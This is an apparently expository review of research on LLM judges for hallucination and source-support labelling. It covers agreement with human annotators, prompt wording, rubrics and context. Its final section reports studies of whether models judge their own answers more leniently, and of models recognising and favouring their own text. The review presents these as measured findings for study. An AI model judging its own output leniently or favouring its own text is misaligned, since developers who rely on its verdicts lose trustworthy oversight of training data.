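Unlike ranking, training uses the labels one by one, and in preference training a single wrong label can reverse the preference in a pair. Consistent leniency also does more harm in training. If a judge accepts a certain kind of loose paraphrase from every system, the ranking hardly changes, but a model trained on the accepted answers gets repeated examples of that paraphrase as good work. So although a high rank correlation is good evidence that a judge can compare systems, it is weak evidence that the judge can label training data.

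### Errors in the human labels

So far, the human label has been treated as correct. To test this assumption, Thakur and colleagues took about 15 disagreements between GPT-4o and the NIST judge from each question, 537 pairs in all, and had an independent person judge them from scratch.

| | Matched GPT-4o | Matched the NIST judge | Kappa with GPT-4o | Kappa with the NIST judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
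| NIST judge had worked from scratch | 51% | 31% | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| NIST judge had seen GPT-4o's label | 52% | 37% | 0.27 | 0.07 |

These kappas are low partly because the researchers sampled only pairs on which GPT-4o and the NIST judge disagreed, so the independent judge could match at most one of them on each pair. If the independent judge had accepted every label that GPT-4o and the NIST judge shared, it would have matched GPT-4o on roughly 78% of all pairs judged from scratch and the NIST judge on roughly 70%. Both figures are probably too high, since two judges can agree and still be wrong.

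Human judges made some clear mistakes. One answer sentence says that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, and the NIST judge chose "no support" even though the passage gives both ages as 19. Thakur and colleagues found that human judges sometimes overlooked information in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes chose "full support" for a claim that the passage did not contain, perhaps because they remembered it from elsewhere. GPT-4o made different mistakes. It treated "police" and "security specialists" as the same thing, missed unsupported details at the end of a sentence, and gave partial credit when the passage only shared the sentence's theme.

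Thakur and colleagues take the result as a sign that models can be a reliable alternative to human judges. It suggests that GPT-4o was at least as good as a single NIST judge, and that 56% understates its accuracy. But the independent judge rejected GPT-4o's label in about half of the disputed cases, and one more person's reading doesn't settle what the right labels are. The independent judge chose "full support" for 50% of the disputed pairs, while GPT-4o labelled about half of them "partial" and the NIST judges' most common choice was "no support", at 47%. GPT-4o therefore looks too strict when compared with the independent judge and too lenient when compared with the NIST judges.

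Agreement from a second model is less reassuring than agreement from a second person. Thakur and colleagues gave the disputed pairs to Llama-3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, with the same prompt. On the pairs that the humans had judged from scratch, its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the NIST judges. Both models labelled about half of the pairs "partial", so part of their agreement may come from a shared tendency to choose the middle option.

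Human labels have a different weakness when a person gives one verdict on a long text. Most such data sets have a single human label for each summary, which should be "unfaithful" if even one sentence lacks support. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether annotators follow that rule. They had five open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, judge every sentence in four data sets of summaries. They then scored each summary by the minimum of its sentence verdicts, which is 0 if any sentence fails, as the rule requires, and by the mean, which is 0.67 if one sentence out of three fails.

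The human labels correlated better with the mean than with the minimum for all five models on two of the data sets, and for three of the five models on the other two data sets. With the largest judge, Qwen3-32B, the correlations on HaluEval's summaries were 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum. Annotators seem to often accept a summary when most of it is right.

A simpler explanation would be that the minimum is more sensitive to the judges' errors. A judge that wrongly flags 12% of supported sentences would flag at least one sentence in 64% of fully supported eight-sentence summaries. To address this, Zhang and colleagues proved that the comparison is still valid if the judge's error rate is below a limit that differs between data sets. They also had an annotator label 492 sentences to check that each judge was below it. Qwen3-32B was wrong on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on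 the data set, and Llama-3.1-8B on up to 29%.

An annotator also reviewed summaries that humans had labelled faithful but in which all five judges had flagged a sentence. The annotator found that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unsupported. The share of "faithful" summaries with such a flag varied from 2% in one data set to 40% in another.

When people label long answers by a lenient overall impression, a judge that requires every claim to be supported will seem to reject too much. A developer who picks the judge with the highest agreement may therefore pick the one most likely to overlook small errors. Training on human labels wouldn't avoid the problem, since the model would learn that one invented detail in a good answer is acceptable. A better test is to have both the person and the judge label each sentence or claim separately. Even this doesn't catch every error, since Zhang and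 colleagues also found unsupported claims inside single sentences that annotators had passed.

### Hard cases: FaithBench and FaithJudge

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports much lower figures for model judges. It contains 660 summaries that ten language models wrote of short passages. The best hallucination detector reached a balanced accuracy of 58%, and GPT-4o reached 56%, where guessing gives 50%. Bao and colleagues chose cases that were hard for models of 2024, so these figures don't support the claim, sometimes made, that detection hardly works. They ran five detectors, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, and kept passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. If five detectors split three to two on a summary, at least two of them are wrong, so the average accuracy of these five on such cases can't be high.

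People also found these cases hard to judge. Bao and colleagues used 11 annotators, about half of whom had published research on hallucination, and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of annotators. In the first round, alpha was as low as 0 in places. After the annotators discussed their disagreements, it rose to 0.75 for telling clearly supported summaries from clearly bad ones, and to 0.58 when they also had to pick out doubtful cases.

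Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tried to judge these summaries more accurately with FaithJudge, a method that shows the judge the nine other summaries of the same passage and the annotators' notes on what each one got wrong. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best judge that saw no annotated examples. Both figures exclude the doubtful cases and those the annotators considered harmless, so they aren't directly comparable with the 58%.

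FaithJudge accepted 74 of 396 clearly hallucinated summaries (19%) and rejected 27 of 203 supported ones (13%), giving a kappa of 0.64. It did much worse on summaries with only "benign" hallucinations, which are true or sensible additions like the steel in the Forth Bridge example. It accepted 50 of these 84, and counting all 84 as unsupported raises the false acceptance rate to 26%. Its labels would therefore be unreliable for training a model to leave out such details.

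The judge also needs human notes on other answers about the same passage, which limits the method to settings such as a benchmark that tests many models on a fixed set of documents. Training data usually covers thousands of different sources with no human notes, so a developer should not expect 84% there. The same judge's results without examples are more relevant. With one prompt, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 85% on summaries from RAGTruth, a general data set of annotated hallucinations, and 63% on the harder cases in FaithBench, though the latter figure is partly a result of using GPT-4o to choose those cases.

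### Judges from 2026

Newer models agree with people more closely on some tasks. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tested several recent model judges against the same human labels. Nine models turned short database facts into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a minority language of eastern Germany. People and the judges then rated how faithful each text was to the facts, from 1 to 5. The ratings also reflected omissions and text in the wrong language, so they cover more than support. The researchers adjusted the judges' prompt on 540 texts and held out another 108 for testing.

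| Judge | Weighted kappa, 540 texts | Weighted kappa, separate 108 | Exact agreement, separate 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.744 | 0.739 | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 48.1% |

Weighted kappa gives partial credit when two ratings are close, so these numbers aren't comparable with ordinary kappas, but they are still useful for comparing the judges. The best three differ little. DeepSeek did poorly and got worse on new texts, even though the researchers had used it to adjust the prompt.

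Kimi K3 was more lenient than the annotators, by an amount that depended on whether the facts in the source were true. Kochelka and colleagues used sources containing true facts, invented facts, and false facts such as a wrong date for a famous battle. Kimi's ratings were 0.35 points above the annotators' when the facts were true and 0.16 points above when they were false. A judge of support should be equally strict in both cases. The difference may arise because Kimi misses more problems when a text matches what it learned in training. Labels with this bias would be most lenient on plausible-sounding answers, which readers are least likely to check.

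Other judges are too strict. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests whether models can back up clinical claims with exact quotations. Two annotators and DeepSeek V4 Flash each rated 70 claim-quotation pairs on a three-level scale of support. The model's kappa was 0.86 with one annotator and 0.81 with the other, about the same as the 0.85 between the annotators. In all 14 disagreements, the model gave the lower label. Both annotators agreed with all 30 of its "fully supported" labels, which is what a developer wants from a filter, but with only 30 cases the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. DeepSeek's V4 Pro had much lower agreement when it rated text against database facts, so the task seems to matter at least as much as the model family.

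Models can also differ in strictness on the same claims. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), several models judged whether sources supported claims in AI search answers. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with one annotator on 90.2% of 102 claims and with another on 95.0% of 101 different claims. The researchers balanced each sample so that Gemini had judged half the claims supported, so chance agreement was 50% and the kappas were 0.80 and 0.90. GPT-5.2 was stricter and judged 12 claims unsupported that the first annotator considered supported, apparently because the claims were mildly overstated. Grok 4.1 Fast was more lenient and agreed least with both annotators.

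The direction of a judge's errors can decide which judge to use. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compares model judges with legal experts in marking research answers against a list of requirements, which is a different task from judging support. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at 0.726, but the researchers chose GPT-5.4, at 0.715. Gemini wrongly failed about three items for every one it wrongly passed, while GPT-5.4's errors were nearly balanced. The choice was sensible because the researchers needed fair pass rates. Gemini might have been better for filtering training data because it was stricter.

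A lenient judge is hard to detect from its agreement rate when most of the answers are good. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), people and models checked 130 short descriptions of what a coding model was internally aiming to write. The people approved 122. GPT-5 agreed with them 93.8% of the time, but it accepted seven of the eight descriptions they had rejected, and its kappa was 0.18. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed only slightly more often, at 96.2%, but it accepted just two of the eight and had a kappa of 0.69.

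### Where agreement is high

The next table collects the main results on source support and adds one from *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026). *FACTUM* used Llama-3.1-70B to label whether cited documents backed the claims in long reports, and two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts. An asterisk marks a kappa calculated from published counts or percentages.

| Study | Judge | What it judged | Kappa with humans | Direction of error |
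|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues | GPT-4o | Sentence against web passage, three levels | 0.33* | Lenient |
| Thakur and colleagues | GPT-4o | The same labels, "full" against the rest | 0.47* | About even |
| Tamber and colleagues | o3-mini with annotated examples | Hard summaries, two levels | 0.64* | Slightly lenient |
| Dassen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B | Claim against cited document | 0.68 | – |
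| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | Gemini 3 Flash | Claim in a search answer, two levels | 0.80* and 0.90* | – |
| *Verifiable by Construction* | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Clinical claim against quotation, three levels | 0.86 and 0.81 | Strict |
| Kochelka and colleagues | Kimi K3 | Text against database facts, five levels | 0.71 (weighted) | Lenient |
| *Unjamming Deferrals* | GPT-5.4 | Answer against retrieved text, three levels | 0.40 (weighted) | Slightly lenient |

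The studies differ in many ways, so the table can't show how much each difference affects agreement. The highest kappas come from judging single claims against clear evidence. In the clinical study, the judge compared only one claim with one quotation, so it couldn't miss the relevant line in a long document, and the rest of a good answer couldn't affect its verdict. A developer can create similar conditions by splitting answers into claims and finding the relevant passage for each before asking for a verdict.

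Agreement is also higher with two labels than with several, partly because judges with fewer options agree more often by chance. In the TREC data, merging "partial" with "none" raises agreement from 56% to 74%, but kappa, which corrects for chance, rises only from 0.33 to 0.47. The gain beyond chance comes from removing the boundary that people find hardest to place. In *AuthTrace*, too, most disputes over answer scores were about how much partial credit to give.

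Stronger judges usually do better when the task stays the same. With one prompt in the tests by Tamber and colleagues, average balanced accuracy over four data sets was 59% for Llama-3.1-8B, 74% for Llama-3.3-70B and 77% for GPT-4o. But a strong judge doesn't make up for a vague task. GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.40 on the policy answers, while the much older Llama-3.1-70B reached 0.68 on citations. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), which sorts citation problems in AI search answers into defined categories, the even weaker GPT-4o-mini had kappas of 0.79 to 0.88 with the majority of three annotators, who also agreed closely with one another. In the study by Dassen and colleagues and the one of clinical quotations, the judge's kappa with people was likewise close to the kappa between people, so a low kappa may reflect an unclear question rather than a weak judge.

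A judge that agrees closely with human annotators on one set of examples may not do so on another, even when the task is similar. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses that go beyond source support, found a median kappa of 0.78 across ten studies. In one of the studies it covers, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked medical concepts in their original form, but only 0.24 when the concepts had been altered.

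## How the wording of the question changes the verdict

The agreement studies so far used different answers as well as different questions, so they can't show how much the question itself matters. Valjakka and colleagues at the University of Helsinki gave seven judges the same 900 answers under two instructions, one about support and one about falsehood. For some judges, changing the instruction raised agreement with a human annotator from almost none to a good level.

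### The same answers under two criteria

Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each answered 300 questions from three public question sets. These sets supply short reference answers, often just a name. One annotator labelled all 900 answers and a second independently labelled 300 of them, with a kappa of 0.81. Both looked for false claims, searching the web where necessary, and did not penalise true details that were missing from the reference.

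For an answer a and a reference R, the study writes the two criteria as:

> y_faith(a, R) = 1[∃ c ∈ claims(a) : R ⊭ c]
>
> y_fact(a, R) = 1[∃ c ∈ claims(a) : R ⊨ ¬c ∨ (verifiable(c) ∧ ¬true(c))]

The first formula gives 1, meaning a hallucination, if the reference fails to support at least one claim c. The second gives 1 only if the reference contradicts a claim, or if a claim is specific and false. A true claim that the reference doesn't support, such as the steel in the Forth Bridge example, is therefore a hallucination only under the first formula.

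The support prompt defined a hallucination as "any claim that is not supported by, or contradicted by, the reference answer", and told the judge not to use outside knowledge. The falsehood prompt defined it as a contradiction or a false specific detail, and added that a detail is not contradicted just because the reference omits it. Each cell below gives the judge's kappa with the human labels under the support prompt, then under the falsehood prompt. Judges' verdicts on their own answers raise a separate question, so they are replaced with dashes.

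| Judge | Llama's answers | Gemma's answers | Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 → 0.78 | 0.24 → 0.77 | 0.02 → 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.50 → 0.77 | 0.19 → 0.63 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.54 → 0.66 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.39 → 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 → 0.48 | 0.38 → 0.61 | 0.21 → 0.43 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.57 → 0.59 | – | 0.38 → 0.50 |
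| Llama-3-8B | – | 0.23 → 0.47 | 0.28 → 0.22 |

The wording changed GPT-5.4's verdicts the most. The annotator found nothing false in 147 of Mistral's 300 answers, and GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of these with the support prompt but only 40 with the falsehood prompt. The wording made little difference to Claude Opus 4.7, which rejected 28 with the support prompt and 24 with the falsehood prompt.

Llama-3-8B had the opposite problem. With the falsehood prompt, it accepted 117 of the 153 Mistral answers that contained something false. Like all the other judges, it had earlier passed a test of the same prompt on six simple cases. A few hand-made examples are therefore a poor test of whether a judge will apply a rule to real answers.

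### Separating the criterion from the prompt's length

The falsehood prompt was also longer than the support prompt and included numbered rules and a decision tree, differences that might have caused the improvement. To check, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a structured version of the support prompt and a short version of the falsehood prompt, then ran all four prompts with GPT-5-mini on the 900 answers.

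| Prompt | Kappa | Correct answers rejected (of 499) | False answers accepted (of 401) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support, short | 0.41 | 266 | 13 |
| Support, structured | 0.31 | 317 | 15 |
| Falsehood, short | 0.71 | 60 | 67 |
| Falsehood, structured | 0.74 | 56 | 60 |

The criterion affected the labels more than the prompt's structure did. Changing the criterion altered 30% of the labels with the short prompts and 34% with the structured ones, while changing the structure altered 10% under the support criterion and 4% under the falsehood criterion. The extra structure lowered agreement for the support prompt. GPT-5-mini accepted four to five times as many false answers with the falsehood criterion as with the support criterion.

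Valjakka and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5-mini was rejecting correct answers because of their extra details. They took 140 answers that both annotators had passed and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, delete everything except the core answer, without rewording anything. People checked the results and discarded two. The other 138 fell from an average of 48 words to 16. With the support prompt, GPT-5-mini rejected 73 of the full answers (53%) but only 32 of the trimmed ones (23%).

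In one of these cases, the question was which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference was "Melbourne". The model's answer added that Melbourne is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. GPT-5-mini rejected the full answer but accepted the trimmed one. Extra details can't explain every rejection, because GPT-5-mini rejected 28 answers both with and without them.

Long answers were harder to judge even with the falsehood prompt. The three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more.

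These results don't show that support prompts are bad at measuring support, because the annotators labelled factual correctness. A judge that applied the support criterion perfectly would still have disagreed with them whenever an answer added a true detail that the reference lacked. With references as short as "Melbourne", this would have happened very often. Valjakka and colleagues also ran an entailment model, which only decides whether one text follows from another. It rejected 138 of the 147 correct Mistral answers, almost as many as GPT-5.4 did. GPT-5.4 may have applied the support prompt strictly, while Claude Opus 4.7 accepted harmless additions. If so, GPT-5.4 was the better judge of support, despite its kappa of 0.02, but the study has no human labels for support to test this.

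The gap between the two prompts would probably be smaller with a long source. A company report contains far more information than a one-word reference, so it would omit fewer of the true details in an answer.

### What the judge sees beside the answer

Support prompts do much better when they are scored against human labels of support and the judge can read the whole source. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three judges on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Balanced accuracy was 77.5% to 79.5% with the document and 56.5% to 58.7% without it, not far above chance. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but did not make up for the missing document.

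A judge needs the source to assess support, and leaving it out is especially harmful when the answer is an abstention. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a model replied that it could not tell from the passages. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price per square foot. If the judge does not see the passages, wrong abstentions like this one could enter the training data as examples of good caution.

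Extra material beside the source can also make the verdict worse. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check sentences from news summaries, sometimes with the article and sometimes with a correct human-written summary. The first figure in the third row is calculated from the other two.

| What the judge saw beside the summary | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Balanced accuracy |
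|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 80% | 57% |
| The article | 16% | 31% | 77% |
| The human summary | 5% | 85% | 55% |
| The article and the human summary | 7% | 70% | 62% |

Giving the judge a correct human-written summary along with the article more than doubled the false rejection rate. The judge probably compared the two summaries instead of searching the article, and so rejected sentences about anything the human writer had left out. As in the Helsinki result, a judge treated absence from a short reference as an error, but here that was clearly a mistake because the article supported the rejected sentences.

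The result comes from one judge and one data set, although two repeat runs gave nearly the same figures. It also depends on the task. On HaluEval questions with a single correct answer, a reference answer helped. Balanced accuracy was 92% with the reference alone and 85% with the supporting passage alone, partly because a correct answer mostly repeats the reference. A developer who has reference answers can therefore show them to the judge when only one answer is right, but should leave them out for summaries and other open-ended tasks.

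The judge may not need the whole source. On answers from RAGTruth, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text. It still found 91% of the errors people had marked, compared with 93% with the full source. But its false complaints rose from 3.4 to 3.7 per error-free answer, and the test missed the target the researchers had set in advance. Trimming the source could reduce the compute needed for labelling, but a few more good answers would be lost. Numbering the source sentences and making the judge cite one for every complaint worked better, cutting false complaints to 2.9 with almost no loss in errors found.

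The figures for errors found are less certain than those for false complaints, because another model judged whether each complaint matched an error people had marked. In an earlier comparison on RAGTruth, providing the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91% under a generous matching rule, but made no clear difference under a strict one.

### Rubrics and worked examples

The source and the instructions seem to affect different kinds of error. In a further RAGTruth experiment, Kumar and colleagues varied whether the judge saw the question, the source and a statement of what counts as a defect. The source accounted for all of the gain in errors found, while the statement reduced false complaints the most, by 3.6 per error-free answer. They worked out this split after a related prediction had failed, so it is only suggestive. More detail is not always better. On a different task,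 checking whether answers followed instructions, a list of 25 error types raised the share of errors found by 8 percentage points but also raised the false alarm rate by 19 points.

A rubric can instead be specific to each question. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) tested models that answer questions about audio clips. The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, read a text description of the clip and a rubric of the form "Hallucinated if … Grounded if …". For questions about wider facts, the judge could also search the web, so the study covers more than whether a given source supports an answer.

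The researchers started from a plain prompt and added one component at a time, comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels on 1,000 responses. The rubrics increased agreement the most. Six worked examples (three grounded, three hallucinated) and a final revision of the prompt raised it further, but web search changed it little. The finished judge's agreement with people had a kappa of 0.80, compared with 0.88 between people.

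One example of the need for rubrics is a clip of solo piano paired with a question about which violin technique the player uses. A rubric that requires the reply to correct the false premise would reject "I cannot identify a violin technique from this clip", even though that reply invents nothing. Labels from such a rubric would teach a model to treat honest abstention as hallucination. Three versions of the rubrics gave kappas of 0.72, 0.78 and 0.80, so even moderate rewording had some effect.

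The final 0.80 is probably too high. Soi and colleagues revised the rubrics and prompt by studying disagreements on the annotated responses, took the six examples from the same set, and kept the versions that agreed best with the annotators. The annotators could also see the rubric while they labelled, so some of the agreement comes from the judge and the annotators following the same rubric. Sharing the rubric is a sensible way to produce consistent labels, but it doesn't test whether the rubric is right.

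Clearer instructions also help people agree. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (*PRISM*, 2026) trained a model to read a second model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it writes, and list the instructions that second model had been given. People then marked each listed instruction as grounded or hallucinated. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.53 at first and 0.75 on a second set, after the researchers clarified how to treat paraphrases and implied instructions.

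The judge, Gemma-4-31B, at first had a kappa of only 0.44 with the agreed human labels. The researchers made its prompt more explicit about unsupported goals, prohibitions and added conditions, and kappa rose to 0.71. They appear to have used the same 113 items before and after, so part of the gain may come from fitting the prompt to those items. GPT-5.5, a model from a different family, reached 0.76 on the same labels. On these figures, revising the prompt helped much more than changing the judge.

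The judge's final prompt counts a listed instruction as grounded if the source contains an instruction of the same type, even if the details are wrong. If the user asked for 100 words and the list says "write 200 words", the judge should mark this as grounded. Gressel and colleagues included the rule because a separate score already penalised wrong details. But many developers would not want it, and one who borrowed the prompt because of its kappa of 0.71 would get labels that mark instructions with wrong numbers as grounded.

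### One reading in every label

A judge must interpret a vague question, and its interpretation then affects every label of the same kind. Suppose a developer uses GPT-5.4 to filter Mistral's 300 answers for training. Based on the Helsinki figures, the support prompt would keep three answers, all correct, while the falsehood prompt would keep 124, of which 17 (14%) contain something false. The first set is too small to train on, and the second may include many true details that are not in the reference.

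Those details are harmless in training data for a quiz assistant, but not for one that answers from contracts. Collecting more labels with the same prompt doesn't help, because the extra labels will be based on the same reading of the question.

A stronger judge doesn't remove the ambiguity either. With the support prompt, GPT-5.4 agreed with the annotator less than the weaker GPT-5-nano did on all three sets of answers. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, both frontier models, applied the same definition very differently. A developer who switched from one to the other halfway through a project could change what the labels mean without editing the prompt. The ESG-Bench prompt allows even more variation because its phrase "the answer" is unclear.

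To remedy this, the developer should decide in advance how to judge borderline cases and write those rules into the prompt. The main cases are true statements that the source doesn't contain, loose paraphrases, partly supported answers and abstentions. People should then label a sample by the same rules. The developer should set part of that sample aside while revising the prompt, so that it gives a fair test of how often the model agrees with the people.

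Before paying for human labels, a developer can also run two plausible wordings on the same few hundred answers and read the answers whose verdicts differ. If the wordings differ only in format, few verdicts should change, as with GPT-5-mini, where 4% to 10% did. If a third change, the two prompts probably express different criteria, and the developer has to choose between them.

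## Whether a model judges its own answers less well than others'

The wording of the question affects a judge's verdict on every answer, whoever wrote it. A model may also overlook unsupported claims in its own answers that it would catch in another model's.

### Three explanations for a missed error

In the earlier example, the company report gives water use as 40 million cubic metres. A model answers "14 million" and then, when asked to judge that answer, says the report supports it. The model may be a lenient judge that accepts most answers, whoever wrote them. It may judge its own answers more leniently than other models'. Or it may have read the wrong row of a table when it answered, and the same wrong row when it judged.

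The remedy depends on the cause. If the model is too lenient with all answers, a stricter prompt or a better judge helps. If it favours its own text, a different judge of the same quality would be enough. If it misreads the table both when answering and when judging, a different judge is also needed, but it must read the table correctly.

| Explanation | What a study needs | Result that would show it |
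|---|---|---|
| General leniency | Reliable labels for answers by several models | The judge accepts many unsupported answers from every model |
| Extra leniency towards its own answers | Several models that all judge the same answers, including their own | The author accepts its own errors more often than its general leniency predicts |
| Repeating its own misreading | Errors that models made while reading the same source the judge sees | The author accepts the error, and also accepts it when another model makes it |

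A model may score lower when judging its own answers than when judging other models' answers because its mistakes are subtle and any judge would often miss them. To rule this out, other models need to judge the same answers. The estimate from ESG-Bench that GPT-4o missed about 59% of its own errors lacks this comparison, so it may reflect how subtle the errors were.

### Planted errors in the Eval-Pair Matrix

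In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had three models judge their own and one another's answers. They started with 300 questions from GaRAGe, a data set with source passages and human-written answers. For each question, a model picked one fact that the answer depended on and replaced it with a plausible false one in every passage that mentioned it. In one case, the model changed the rise in attendance in the WNBA, the US women's basketball league, during Caitlin Clark's first season from 48% to 35%.

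GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered the questions from the altered passages, then judged all the answers against the original passages. As judges, they were not told who had written an answer or that the passages had been changed. An answer of "35%" therefore matched the altered passage but was wrong according to the original.

This produced 897 usable answers and 2,683 verdicts. The main results cover the 275 questions whose alterations passed five checks, including a check that no trace of the original fact remained. The table shows how often each judge flagged an answer that contained the planted error.

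| Judge | GPT-5.4's answers | Grok's answers | Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.1% (own) | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 77.8% | 79.6% (own) | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4% | 85.0% | 90.6% (own) |

GPT-5.4 caught 78.1% of the planted errors in its own answers and an average of 82.4% in the other models' answers. The errors in GPT-5.4's answers seem to have been harder to spot, since Grok caught only 77.8% of them, so the gap may not be due to self-leniency. Gemini did best on its own answers, but the other two judges also did best on Gemini's.

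A simple calculation can separate these effects by assuming that the share of errors caught depends only on how strict the judge is and how easy the author's errors are to spot. Fitted to the six pairings in which one model judges another, it predicts that GPT-5.4 would catch 79.1% of the errors in its own answers, Grok 80.3% and Gemini 90.5%. The actual figures are 78.1%, 79.6% and 90.6%, so no judge was more than about one percentage point below the prediction.

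Selvam and Ghosh reached the same conclusion by comparing verdicts on individual answers. For each answer with a planted error, they took the verdict of the model that wrote it (1 for a flag, 0 for none) and subtracted the average verdict of the other two judges. The mean difference was −0.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to +1.7. F1, which combines the share of planted errors caught with the share of flagged answers that contained one, averaged 84.4 for models judging their own answers and 83.4 for models judging others' answers.

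General leniency was much larger. The judges together missed 232 of 1,371 planted errors, or 17%. When an answer gave both the true and the false value, they missed a third of the errors. A person reviewed nine of the misses and found that six were genuine. The other three answers had not really adopted the false claim, so the true miss rate may be somewhat lower.

When answers did not contain the planted error, the judges flagged their own 4.3 percentage points less often than the other two judges did (confidence interval −6.6 to −2.0). The rates were roughly 16% and 21%, calculated from the published totals. A person who reviewed 25 of the flags found that the judge had caught a different, real error in 22 cases, and found no clear false alarms, so the lower rate may not mean fewer false alarms.

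Selvam and Ghosh attribute the gap to a mismatch between their labels, which recorded only the planted error, and the judges' instructions to flag any error. They say it is not evidence of self-leniency. But the mismatch applies equally to all three judges, so it doesn't explain why the model that wrote the answers flags fewer errors. If nearly all these flags are correct, a judge that raises fewer of them is probably missing more real errors. This suggests some leniency towards a model's own work, though the finding is uncertain because the review was small and had only one reviewer.

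Of these 209 flags, 176 concerned abstentions or reports of conflicting evidence. A model may therefore accept its own statement that the passages don't contain the answer slightly too often. This would matter to a developer who trains a model on abstentions.

The study can't test whether models repeat their own misreadings. The models that wrote the answers had read their passages correctly, since the passages did say 35%, and they later judged the answers against a different text that gave the correct figure. By contrast, a model that confuses two rows of a table when answering would see the same confusing table when judging. The near-zero result for planted errors therefore doesn't conflict with the ESG-Bench estimate, and it isn't evidence that self-judgements are as good as independent ones.

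To test for repeated misreading, researchers could run the same crossed design with unaltered passages, have people label the errors that occur naturally, and look for mistakes that two models share. A judge that accepts such a mistake from both models has probably misread the source again, while one that accepts it only in its own answer is favouring itself.

### Two small judges in the Helsinki study

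Two of the judges that Valjakka and colleagues tested had also written some of the answers. The next table compares them with Qwen2.5-7B, a third small judge that had written none, by the share of false answers each accepted under the prompt about falsehood. The percentages are calculated from the published error counts.

| Judge | Llama's 134 false answers | Gemma's 114 false answers | Mistral's 153 false answers |
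|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 85 (63%, own) | 58 (51%) | 117 (76%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 37 (28%) | 38 (33%, own) | 61 (40%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 (26%) | 35 (31%) | 52 (34%) |

Llama and Gemma each missed false answers at about the same rate whether the answers were their own or other models'. Llama missed 63% of its own false answers and 66% of those by the other two models combined, so its high miss rate on its own answers reflects that it was a very lenient judge, not that it had particular trouble seeing its own mistakes. Gemma missed 33% of its own false answers and 34% of the others'.

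Llama's results weakly suggest that it is worse at catching its own false answers than other models'. It caught more of Gemma's false answers than of its own, even though Qwen found Gemma's slightly harder to catch than Llama's. Mistral's answers point the other way, and with about 100 to 150 false answers per model, differences of this size could easily be chance.

Valjakka and colleagues report these rows for completeness and do not claim that they show self-judgement to be unbiased. The judges also had a short reference answer, so the results measure how well they spot falsehoods when given the right answer. Still, it is fairly clear that Llama-3-8B's labels would not become usable if it judged another model's answers, and that having a different model judge Llama-3-8B's answers would cut the number of missed errors by more than half.

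### Do models prefer their own writing?

Much of the research on models judging their own answers uses a different task, in which the judge picks the better of two answers. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that leading models could recognise their own text and tended to favour it. Models that recognised their own text more reliably also favoured it more strongly, and fine-tuning increased both the recognition and the preference.

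A model may be right to pick its own answer, because a strong model often writes the better one. Barzdukas and colleagues therefore had a panel of three other models decide which of two news summaries was better. They called a judge's preference for its own summary legitimate if the panel agreed and illegitimate if it disagreed.

The researchers tried to remove the illegitimate preferences from Llama-3.1-8B by adjusting its internal activations while it judged. Three of their four adjustments reversed 97% of the illegitimate choices but also reversed between 47% and 93% of the legitimate ones. Adding a warning about self-preference to the prompt corrected none of the illegitimate choices.

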